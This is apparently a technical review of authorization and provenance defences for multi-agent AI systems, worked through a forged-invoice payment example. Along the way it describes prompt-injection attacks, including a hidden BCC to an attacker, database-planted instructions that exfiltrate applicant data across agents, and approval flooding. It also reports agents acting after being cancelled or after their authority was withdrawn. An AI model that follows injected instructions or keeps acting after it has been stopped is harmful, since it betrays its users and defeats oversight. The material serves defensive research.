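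AGNTCY requires that the declaration only narrow what the caller was already permitted to do. The caller writes the declaration, so if the finance agent treated it as a permission, any caller could gain the right to pay invoices by declaring `pay-invoice`. The finance agent must also keep enforcing its own policy, because a compromised assistant could declare a harmless operation and describe a harmful one in the text. No such extension exists yet.

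As with a macaroon's caveats, combining two scopes in *Bounded Agents* (2026) can only narrow the permission. A scope there has four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted action types *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. Two scopes combine like this:

```text
S1 ⊓ S2  =  ( R1 ∩ R2,  A1 ∩ A2,  D1 ∩ D2,  X1 ∪ X2 )
```

The combined scope permits only the resources, actions and data that both scopes permit, and forbids every combination that either one forbids. If the assistant may make payments and read statements but declares only a payment, the combined scope permits only the payment. Adding `change-bank-details` to the declaration has no effect, because the assistant's own scope doesn't include it.

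This works because software can compare two lists. Comparing other kinds of limit requires a rule for which of two values is narrower, and *Overlaying Governance* notes that this ordering differs between fields of work. The ordering is obvious for 480 and 500 euros, but less so for "office supplies" and "printing". Free text has no such ordering. AGNTCY concludes that the user's stated objective can help a person decide but can't serve as a limit downstream. PAuth is a partial exception because its servers derive limits from prose, but that prose must leave nothing to interpret.

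### What the user sees and what she approves

If software derives the permission, Ana can at least check the result. In *Agent Operation Authorization*, an internet draft by Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), the agent proposes a policy in code, and the authorization server presents it to the user in plain language. In their example, the user says "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The server shows her a more exact version, which lets the agent add items "under $50" during that day's promotion, until 23:59. When she agrees, the server issues a token with a signed record of the displayed text, her click and the time. Anyone settling a later dispute can then rely on what she saw, even if the agent misread her original words.

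The draft's own example shows that the displayed text and the policy can differ. The text reads "under $50", but the policy permits a transaction of exactly $50. The policy also checks only the amount, so it doesn't distinguish putting an item in the cart from buying it. Elsewhere the draft gives midnight to 6 a.m. as a possible meaning of "night", which doesn't fit the 23:59 deadline. These are mistakes in an illustration, but a signature on the displayed text would not reveal any of them.

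Kodathala and colleagues avoid this by building the text from the call itself. Their system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, on a separate machine:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call, such as a payment with all its arguments.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form and computes a hash of it.
3. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway has generated from those arguments. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
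4. If the user approves, her phone signs a value that includes the hash.
5. The gateway carries out the stored call, once. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them.

The last step closes a gap in many existing products. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten programs for running agents and were able to test eight approval features for this gap. In four of them, somebody could change the action after the user had approved it. They also tested MCP's elicitation feature, which lets a server ask the user a question through a form. A payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical questions, and both went through after the user accepted. MCP's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode, so the result applies only to servers that use the form anyway.

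The source of the text that approvers read affected their decisions even when the approved action could not change. In one test, a user had asked an agent to email a report to her boss, and the agent secretly added a blind copy to an attacker. Fifteen current language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they read the agent's own description, but refused it when they read the card, which listed both recipients. Across 23 such attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's descriptions and 98% from the cards.

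The cards also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests. In most of those refusals, the models cited placeholder text that the researchers had left in the test messages. Without those particular refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. But real cards will contain confusing details too, and showing an approver more information gives it more to object to.

Kodathala and colleagues also simulated human approvers on AgentDojo attacks in which the agent lied about its action. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the simulated user saw the agent's description, and 3% of the time when she saw the card and compared it with her task. When she believed whatever the agent wrote, the rate stayed at 54% even with the card, because the card included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. These figures follow largely from the assumptions about the user,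 so they don't show how often a payment company's customers would notice a changed account number.

### Many prompts or one broad consent

Accurate cards don't help if the user stops reading them. In five of the audited programs, an agent could raise 20 approval requests in one turn. Even with ASU's limits on the number of requests, flooding the simulated user succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes asking users for permission less often. Each tool would list the scopes it needs in its description. Before starting a job, the agent would collect the scopes for all the steps, drop any that a broader one already covers, and request the rest together. An agent that has to read a document, update it and create a calendar event would ask once for `drive.write` and `calendar.write`. The user gets one prompt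 for each authorization server, and the job doesn't fail halfway because a permission is missing.

Jia and Peng acknowledge two drawbacks. The agent still holds the permission for the first step during the last one, and keeps it after the job ends unless somebody revokes it. A user who sees a long list of scopes may also approve it blindly. They suggest exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step, revoking it at the end, and grouping the requested scopes by step on the consent page. The draft, which expired in August 2026, assumes that the agent knows its steps in advance, so it would not work for most of Ana's dispute.

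Kodathala and colleagues compared approval policies in simulated sessions of ten tasks, in which every prompt made the user more likely to approve the next:

| When the system asks | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| Before every action with consequences | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

The small difference between the last two rows is weak evidence, since the ranking changes with the assumed rate of fatigue. Under the selective policy, most successful attacks were actions the system allowed without asking. Fewer prompts therefore help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that can do harm.

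A user can give broad or precise consent with a single click, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of how much authority they have given away. For invoice 2071, Ana could confirm the structured permission once, at the start, and the payment company could ask again only if something unusual came up. Under ASU's policy, a first-time recipient is a reason to ask, so the attacker's account would trigger a second prompt. That prompt would show Ana an account number the company had never paid on her behalf, though she would still need something to compare it with.

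## Should data carry a record of where it came from?

When Ana pays the altered invoice, every credential is valid and so is the delegation chain. The fault is in the account number passed to the payment call, and only provenance metadata would record where that number came from.

Recording where data came from is easy when ordinary code copies it from one place to another. It gets harder once a language model has read the data, because the model's output doesn't show which parts of its input it used. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a function that takes an agent's action and returns the inputs whose instructions the agent followed. The paper presents this function as an ideal that real defences can only approximate, because software has to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network.

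### How labels combine

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, avoids this problem by assuming that a model may have used everything it read. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, and whatever the model writes gets the combined labels of all its inputs. In the version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, a label has two parts. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with it. The other lists who may read it. Combining two labels can only make the result stricter:

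```text
Trust:    trusted + untrusted  =  untrusted

Readers:  {Ana, assistant, finance agent} ∩ {Ana, assistant}
                               =  {Ana, assistant}
```

Suppose the assistant's model reads Ana's instruction, which is trusted, and the emailed invoice, which isn't. Anything it writes afterwards is untrusted, even a sentence that only repeats Ana's words. If the model has also read a bank statement that only Ana and her assistant may see, the assistant isn't allowed to send the model's output to the finance agent.

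Just before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must depend only on trusted data, and data may go only to people on its list of readers. The second rule prevents a message from revealing a secret to anyone not on the secret's list, though it doesn't stop an injected instruction from triggering the message.

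In Ana's case, the labels on the payment call would be:

| Part of the call | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to pay | Ana's instruction | Trusted |
| Payee: Harbour Print | Ana's instruction | Trusted |
| Amount: 480 euros | The PDF | Untrusted |
| Account number | The PDF | Untrusted |

Like AgentCap's rule for sensitive arguments, a rule that every argument must be trusted would block genuine emailed invoices along with the forged one. A more useful rule would accept an untrusted amount up to Ana's ceiling but require a trusted account number. The finance agent would then have to get the number from somewhere else, such as Ana's record of earlier payments to Harbour Print, and the money would go to the real supplier. If she had never paid Harbour Print before, somebody would have to phone the supplier, because the label can show only that a number has no trusted source, not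 that it is wrong.

### CaMeL and FIDES

An agent that only adds labels to its conversation soon becomes useless, because once its model has read an untrusted PDF, everything the model proposes is untrusted too, including payments unrelated to the PDF. Two designs from 2025 deal with this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan.

CaMeL, the defence that Ji and colleagues defeated with a false visitor's ID, uses two models. According to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the environment, such as its tools, and writes a short Python program. For Ana's invoice it might look like this:

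```python
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
details = ask_second_model(invoice, "amount and account number")
make_payment("Harbour Print", details.account, details.amount)
```

The second model reads the PDF but has no tools to act on it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which others, and checks the policy at each tool call. A sentence hidden in the PDF can change the amount or the account number but can't add a fourth line to the program.

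FIDES, from Microsoft, also stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names. But the planning model can open a variable, which makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. In the full design, it can also ask a second model a question and allow only certain answers, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can accept such an answer because one bit is unlikely to contain a working injection.

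Both designs can require a tool's arguments to be trusted, but their developers and later researchers mostly tested them without that requirement. The policies in Costa and colleagues' evaluation did not check whether arguments were trusted, and Peters-Gill and colleagues configured no policies. In either set-up, the program above could pay the forger. The attack rates from these tests therefore show how well the designs stop injected instructions, but give little evidence of how well they handle altered data.

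### Attack rates, completed tasks and cost

The first results for FIDES are now mainly of historical interest. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, injected instructions succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with the checks on. Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, so the labels were guaranteed to be right. FIDES with its checks on also completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. Many of these tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

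In 2026, several of the same researchers built a successor called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, noticed that the planner in FIDES didn't know the policies and kept proposing calls that the code would refuse. Prudentia's planner sees the policies and the labels, and has to give a reason before it opens a variable. They compared the designs on AgentDojo's harmless tasks, counting how often a person would have to approve a call. These are the results with GPT-5:

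| Agent | Tasks completed, with approvals | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, every consequential call needs approval | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Labels only | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

On these figures, labels reduce the number of interruptions without reducing the number of completed tasks. The gain depends on the model, though. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%). It also cost more, at about 3.9 cents per banking task, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for labels only. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost, and most companies would pay a few cents to avoid interrupting an employee.

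They also tested Prudentia under attack on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Injected text diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user's task was always to comment on or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading untrusted text.

Prudentia avoids some approval prompts through a new kind of approval, in which a person endorses a piece of data as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again, instead of prompting for each call. But if Ana glanced at the invoice PDF and endorsed it, the forged account number would become trusted too, and even a policy that checked the arguments would let the payment through.

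### Using information without taking orders from it

A single trusted-or-untrusted mark is too crude for the invoice, which is a reasonable source for the amount but a poor one for the account number. Zhou and Zhang offer a better principle, that information can guide an agent's decision without having the authority to change its permissions. In their example, an agent is allowed to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted company directory identifies the contact as Alice, and the agent may rely on it. A retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory only fills in a detail the user left open, while copying in Bob would require a new permission.

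This suggests giving each source a role. For Ana's payment the roles might be:

| Source | What it may settle | What it may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's instruction | The supplier, the ceiling and the deadline | |
| The invoice | The amount, up to the ceiling | The ceiling or the account number |
| Ana's record of past payments | The account number | Whether to pay |

A source's role also matters when it gives the kind of yes-or-no answer that FIDES can accept. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a confidential draft is approved for release. A false "yes" would send the draft outside the organisation. Restricting the answer to yes or no makes it hard to smuggle in an instruction, but it doesn't give the source the right to approve the release.

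The principle still allows agents to take instructions from documents. A user can decide in advance that her manager's task list may direct the agent within a fixed set of actions. The instructions then get their authority from the user's grant, and the code can check each one against that grant.

Sources are harder to track once an agent summarizes them. If one agent writes "the invoice is for 480 euros and the payment is approved", the next agent can't tell that the first half came from a PDF and the second from Ana, or that Ana approved only one account. Zhou and Zhang propose linking each claim in a summary to the original evidence and noting what that source is allowed to decide. They list this as an open research problem, because a model may merge several sources into one sentence.

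### When agents hand data to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL still works when one protected agent hands work to another. They asked a lead agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The lead agent got the data from a database agent, had a second model summarise it, and told a notification agent to send the summary. All three agents ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database, and the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

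CaMeL had kept the instruction away from every planning model until the last handover. The lead agent then pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats messages from the lead agent as orders from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove, under mild assumptions, that any hierarchy of two or more agents with a source of untrusted data is vulnerable to it, even if each agent is secure on its own.

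Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which it can't see. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels when they cross to the next agent. A message about Ana's invoice could look like this (the label fields are invented):

```json
{
  "message": "Pay invoice 2071 from Harbour Print with the values provided.",
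  "variables": {
    "amount_eur": { "value": 480, "trust": "untrusted",
                    "source": "invoice.pdf" },
    "account":    { "value": "number from the PDF", "trust": "untrusted",
                    "source": "invoice.pdf" }
  }
}
```

For the test, Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration. Four of the models gave these success rates for the attacks:

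| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In these results, from October 2026, the two strongest models resisted almost all of the attacks without such defences, so the benchmark can no longer show much benefit from adding them. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods got past every leading model tested. A company that protects payments against determined attackers still has a reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model.

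Agents complete fewer tasks with this guarantee. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Dividing the messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning before seeing any data, and little from carrying labels between agents. The guarantee also depends on an interpreter that can leave a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it.

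*SafeFlow* (2026) describes another way to carry labels between agents, using labels for risks such as access to a password or an attempt to send data outside. Software copies the labels along with every message and retrieval, and blocks a dangerous combination unless a rule establishes that the task needs the action and that its target is authorized. Zhou and Zhang say a language model assigns the labels, so a mistake by that model can spread through the whole system.

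### Why should another company believe a label?

In multi-CaMeL's tests, one developer controlled all the agents and the interpreter, but Ana's assistant and the finance agent belong to different companies. A compromised assistant could mark the forged account number as trusted. If the assistant's operator signed the label, the finance agent could verify who had signed it but not whether it was accurate.

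The receiver could make its own label from what it has verified. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes that an agent label a message's contents with the verified sender when the message arrives, and keep that label on them in its memory and later results. The finance agent could then record that the account number came from the assistant's operator without accepting the operator's assessment of it. But the label would identify only the most recent sender, and an authenticated message can still contain malicious instructions.

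A signature from the original source would be stronger. If Harbour Print signed its invoices and the payment company already knew Harbour Print's key, the company could verify the account number directly, however many agents had handled it, and the forged PDF would fail the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly suggests that a signature on software documentation or on a known maintainer's code could justify a more permissive label. This works only if suppliers sign their invoices and somebody has matched each key to the right supplier.

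A warning needs less evidence than an assurance. If the finance agent believes the assistant's warning that the account number is untrusted, the worst result is an unnecessary check. A protocol could therefore carry unsigned warnings, provided that receivers treat unlabelled data as untrusted and demand evidence for anything marked as trusted. For the same reason, a declared operation can narrow a permission but not widen it.

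Lists of permitted readers are harder to enforce in another company. Once the finance company has Ana's bank statement, its software can read a label that forbids passing the statement on, but the label can't prevent copying. Before sending the statement, Ana's assistant has to decide whether the finance company will respect the label.

Networks for classified government data offer a precedent. The Internet Protocol's 1981 specification includes an optional field for a packet's security classification, and equipment that supports the field can keep a secret packet off an unclassified link. This works where one authority configures all the machines. On the public internet, a sender can write any classification in the field, and ordinary traffic omits it.

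MCP may get its own labels. In March, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features. One is a draft on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. Even if MCP standardizes the labels, the receiver would still need a reason to believe them.

### What rewriting does to a label

Even an accurate label can get lost inside an agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that models paraphrase, combine and rewrite their inputs, so the labeled words may not appear in the output. According to *Kairos* (2026), nobody has yet solved the problem of tracking a single value through a language model.

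Cautious systems therefore keep every label that might apply. *Agent libOS* (2026) never drops a label just because the data seems not to have affected the model's output. When an agent stores something, Kairos attaches the combined labels of everything the agent has read so far. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, saves labels with files so they still apply in later sessions. Otherwise an agent could remove a label by writing the data to a file and reading it back.

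The price is label creep, in which labels spread until most of the agent's data counts as untrusted or unshareable. *APPA* (2026) proves what happens to an agent's label after *n* steps, where each step adds a set of readers *A* and a trust level *t*:

```text
readers  =  R0 ∩ A1 ∩ A2 ∩ ... ∩ An
trust    =  min(t0, t1, t2, ..., tn)
```

Neither value can recover by itself. If one input in ten is untrusted and the inputs are independent, the chance that an agent has read only trusted data after 20 inputs is about 12% (0.9^20). The chance falls further along a chain of companies, because each agent combines the labels it received with those of its own inputs.

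*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulator to vary how many agents a system had, how they were connected and which tools each one held. These choices strongly affected how far labels spread, but no arrangement fully prevented the loss of useful work. Even a well-designed system therefore needs a person or process to remove labels.

*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs really flowed into a tool call so that unnecessary labels can be removed. On an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding which documents to cite in a report. But payments would lose much of the certainty that makes information-flow control attractive, because an attacker can keep trying until a label goes missing.

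An account number is easier to trace to its source than a paragraph. Code can copy it from a signed invoice or a payment record without passing it through a model, so its label depends only on that source. A protocol could include provenance only for a few such values, where an error would cause serious harm, and avoid most label creep. A market report that a model has written from forty web pages has no such values, so a cautious receiver would have to treat all of it as untrusted.

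## How is delegated authority withdrawn or used up?

On Thursday morning Ana phones Harbour Print, learns that the invoice is forged, and tells her assistant to cancel the payment. But the finance agent already holds a Biscuit token for one payment of up to 500 euros, valid until the end of Friday. If the agent presents the token that afternoon, it will pass the payment tool's checks on the signatures, payee, amount and date.

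A better-designed token would not help, because an offline check uses only the token, the issuer's public key, the request and the time. Ana's cancellation changes none of these, so the result is the same as if she had never phoned. The payment company needs information newer than the token to learn of the withdrawal. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares a token to a processor's cached copy of data, which is correct when made but goes out of date when the original changes. As Parakhin notes, the OpenID Foundation's white paper calls revocation across chains of offline tokens "largely unsolved".

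A change of mind is only one reason to withdraw authority. Surapani and colleagues also list a finished task, a new prompt or model, a poisoned memory, a leaked credential and a detected injection. Some of these events happen to agents far more often than employees leave a company.

### Ways to learn of a withdrawal

| Method | How the payment company finds out | How long a withdrawn token still works | Main cost |
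|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | The issuer refuses to renew the token | Until it expires | Frequent renewals |
| Revocation list | It downloads a list of withdrawn tokens | Until the next download | Distributing the list |
| Online check | It asks the issuer on every call | Hardly at all | The issuer sees every call, and an outage stops them all |
| Check of the whole chain | It asks about every delegation behind the token | Hardly at all | One more check for each handover |

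OAuth has a standard way to ask an authorization server to revoke a token, but a receiver that checks tokens offline still has to get notice of the revocation by one of these routes. Checking the whole chain lets anyone in it cut off everything below them, but it adds a delay that grows with the depth of the chain, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). The same proposal mentions a more compact kind of list, a cryptographic accumulator. The issuer publishes one short value that stands for the whole set of valid tokens, and each token includes a proof that it belongs to the set, but the receiver still has to fetch a recent value.

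### Ten-minute and one-minute tokens

Suppose that an attacker takes over the finance agent and makes two calls a second with a token that doesn't limit their number. If the issuer withdraws the permission just after issuing a ten-minute token, the attacker can still make 1,200 calls (2 × 600 seconds). If the withdrawal comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is 600. Shorter tokens reduce the exposure and increase the traffic in the same proportion:

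| | Calls after withdrawal, worst case | Average | Requests to the issuer per hour, one agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute token | 1,200 | 600 | 6 | 6,000 |
| One-minute token | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60,000 |
| Online check on every call | About 0 | About 0 | 7,200 | 7,200,000 |

For 1,000 agents, one-minute tokens cause 54,000 more requests an hour than ten-minute tokens, or 15 more a second, which an ordinary server can handle. Outages are a bigger worry. If the authorization server fails for two minutes, all the agents with one-minute tokens will lose access before it recovers, compared with about a fifth of those with ten-minute tokens.

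Online checks seem burdensome here only because this agent acts so often. An agent that pays one invoice a day needs one check a day. The payment company could therefore check online before it moves money and rely on expiry when an agent only reads a balance.

Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, proposes limiting the number of uses as well. In one simulation, an agent made 100 calls per unit of time and lost its permission at the start. It made 6,000 unauthorized calls with a token that lasted 60 units, 2,400 with periodic checks, and 500 when the issuer broadcast the withdrawal immediately but the message took five units to arrive. With a token that needed renewal after 50 calls, it made 50. The simulation calculated these numbers from formulas, so they confirm little beyond the arithmetic. In a second simulation, with ten agents that made calls more slowly, the use limit allowed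 about 32 unauthorized calls, slightly more than expiry (30) and about twice as many as the broadcast (15).

A use limit also doesn't control which calls an attacker makes, as Parakhin acknowledges. Fifty payments could do much more harm than 6,000 balance checks. Enforcing the limit also requires keeping an accurate count of uses. If the payment company runs two data centres that don't share a count, a token meant for one payment can be used for two.

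### Agents with more than one source of authority

Withdrawal gets harder when the delegations form a network. Suppose that Ana also has a bookkeeping agent, which uses the same finance agent for her regular bills, and that the finance agent relies on a helper at another company:

```text
Ana -> assistant ---------+
                          +--> finance agent --> helper
Ana -> bookkeeping agent -+
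```

Ana now withdraws the authority her assistant delegated to the finance agent. If the withdrawal cascades to the finance agent and everything below it, her regular bills go unpaid too. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. The opposite mistake happens when there is no bookkeeping agent and a company cascades the withdrawal only through its own records. The finance agent then loses its authority, but the helper at the other company keeps its own.

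VERA, short for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, withdraws a single delegation and calculates who depended on it. Write G for the network of delegations, e for the withdrawn one, and reach(G) for all the agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to Ana:

```text
agents that lose authority  =  reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

In the diagram, no agent loses authority, because the finance agent and its helper are still connected to Ana through the bookkeeping agent. Without the bookkeeping agent, both would lose their authority.

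Software has to calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. If Ana withdraws both delegations to the finance agent and software checks each withdrawal separately, each check finds that nobody loses authority, because the other delegation is still in place. But with both gone, the finance agent has no authority left. Liu and colleagues found that, in about 21% of cases in random networks, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that had lost authority.

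They also recorded 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. A full cascade picked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of them, and a cascade confined to one company did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time because its own formula defined the right answer. The more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with more than one source of authority, though the researchers designed these workflows.

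Each delegating company signs its delegations so that another company can verify the result. The company behind each receiving agent also signs a complete list of the delegations it has accepted, so nobody can make an agent look disconnected by omitting a delegation. Checking a proof for a network of 2,000 agents took about half a second. A receiver runs this check when a withdrawal arrives, not on every call.

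VERA assumes that any one path to Ana is enough. A payment that needs two directors' consent would require a different formula. VERA also leaves out how withdrawals are delivered, so its calculation is correct only for the withdrawals that the payment company has received.

When a delegation is withdrawn, an agent's remaining authority doesn't justify finishing every job it has started. The finance agent may still pay Ana's regular bills, but the forged invoice came through the withdrawn delegation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires such a job to be explicitly attached to another current grant that is sufficient by itself before it can continue. Otherwise, the agent's remaining authority would in effect restore the withdrawn delegation.

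### Work that continues after a stop

Ana's assistant may crash, or stop on her orders, while the finance agent's helper carries on. Both MCP and A2A let a client ask to cancel a task, but the receiving side commits only to trying. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in widely used agent frameworks, actions could still take effect after an operator had cancelled a run or the run had timed out. If the helper runs on another company's computers, the assistant's operator has even less control because it can't shut down the process. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes this point about agent controls in general.

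One remedy for orphaned agents is a heartbeat. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a child agent's credential works only while the child keeps receiving fresh proof that its parent is running. If the parent stops, the child's authority soon runs out. A heartbeat every minute adds about as much overhead as a token that expires after one minute, and a network failure would also stop healthy agents.

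Even this doesn't reach a payment that is already in a queue. Zhu and Wang tested the problem with a worker process that had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it:

| What the controller did | Late action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement | Accepted (2 of 2 runs) |
| Withdrew the authority in a central record | Accepted (1 of 1) |
| Withdrew it and had the receiving service block it | Refused (2 of 2) |

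The block also held after a restart, and against a process with an outdated copy of the records. These few runs used one computer and no real MCP or A2A service, so they demonstrate a mechanism but don't measure how often it fails. The mechanism is general, though, since withdrawing authority centrally prevents new grants, while only the service that carries out an action can stop one already on its way. If that service can't confirm its block, Zhu and Wang record the outcome as indeterminate, however long the controller has waited.

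**Lapsed approvals** cause a similar failure. An agent reads an approval, prepares the action and carries it out later, when the approval may no longer apply. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action the product took. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

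The remedy is to check authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change. The check must also find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose Ana approves an invoice, the supplier corrects it, and she approves the corrected version but then withdraws that second approval. Software that looks separately for an approval in force and an approval of the current version will find both, although no single approval meets both conditions.

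When one company holds the approval and another holds the account, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation for the exact action. The reservation expires and works only once, and the receiving service uses it up as it makes the change. In tests where agents fixed a program and published it after losing permission to do so, a service that checked only whether the program had changed accepted all 12 publications, while the protected service accepted none. The checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

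Telling an agent that its authority has been withdrawn does not reliably stop it from acting. In a separate test with five models, a timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized changes by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead with the changes, even when they could have looked up the withdrawal.

### Spending limits

A spending limit can be used up without anyone withdrawing it. If two sub-agents each hold a valid copy of Ana's 500-euro limit, they can together spend 1,000 euros.

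The assistant could give each sub-agent 250 euros instead. That works until a message gets lost:

1. Sub-agent B pays a bill for 250 euros.
2. Sub-agent A sends a payment of 250 euros, but the reply never arrives.
3. The assistant assumes that A has failed, takes back its 250 euros and gives them to B, which spends them.
4. A's original payment goes through.

The total is now 750 euros, although the limits never added up to more than 500. The mistake was to treat a timeout as proof that nothing had happened. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prevent it by treating a budget like cash, which its holder can pass on but not copy:

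- **Moving.** When the assistant gives A 250 euros, its own balance falls by 250. While the money is in transit between two companies' records, neither can spend it.
- **Reserving.** Before A sends a payment, trusted software sets aside the most it could cost, under an identifier that stays the same if A tries again.
- **Sending.** The software marks the sum as uncertain and signs a permit. A gateway, the enforcement point in front of the payment service, accepts the payment only with that permit.
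- **Settling.** A signed receipt turns the cost into spent money and releases any remainder. A signed proof that the payment never happened, and never can, releases the whole sum. Without either, the money stays uncertain, or an administrator writes it off for good.

At every moment, the parts must add up to the sum that Ana issued. After A's reply goes missing, they are:

```text
available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued
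    0     +     0      +    0     +    250    +  250  +      0      =  500
```

A's 250 euros aren't available to B. The budget scheme also helps with a problem that Zhou and Zhang raise. A payment service can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but an agent may react to a timeout by splitting the payment or switching to another tool, and the new request won't match the old one. Under the budget scheme, the new request needs money of its own, and there is none left.

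The guarantee rests on nine assumptions. Four are about record-keeping: nobody can forge a grant, every update happens completely or not at all, each grant and transfer has one final outcome, and the MCP and A2A software preserves all the identifiers. Another four are about the receiving side: software recognises the same payment in different formats, the gateway acts on each identifier at most once and refuses outdated requests, no payment costs more than its reservation, and the signed reports are true and never contradict each other. The last is that the agents can't spend money without going through the gateway. The receiving-side assumptions are hard to meet for Ana's payment, because the assistant's operator can't impose them on a payment company.

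Zhu and Wang tested the design with a model checker, which explores every possible sequence of events in a small abstract system, and with a prototype. The model checker explored 16,592 distinct states with two units of budget and two actors, and found no violation. The prototype stayed within budget in all ten scenarios, during which they forcibly killed its processes nine times. When they deliberately added a refund after a timeout, both tests detected the overspending. The prototype did not transfer budgets between separate stores or use a language model or real payment provider. Its results therefore support the accounting rules but provide little evidence about a deployment across three companies.

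They also prove that no protocol can rule out overspending if agents draw on a shared budget after checking only their own records. Suppose one euro is left and the network between two agents fails. Both may spend it, because neither can tell that the other has done so. The agents must either divide the budget beforehand or contact a common record before spending. Dividing it can leave money unused while a bill goes unpaid. If two sub-agents hold 250 euros each and have bills of 300 and 150 euros, the first can't pay until the second passes it 50 euros.

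### What a message can carry

A message can carry facts that were settled before somebody sent it. For facts that can change afterwards, it can at most tell the receiver where to look:

| Fact | What the message can carry | What the receiver must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Ana granted the permission, with these limits | The signed grant | The issuer's public key |
| The permission has not expired | The expiry time | Its own clock |
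| Ana has not withdrawn it | An identifier for the grant, and where to check its status | The issuer's current record, or a recent list |
| Another path still authorizes the agent | The signed delegations | All the withdrawals so far |
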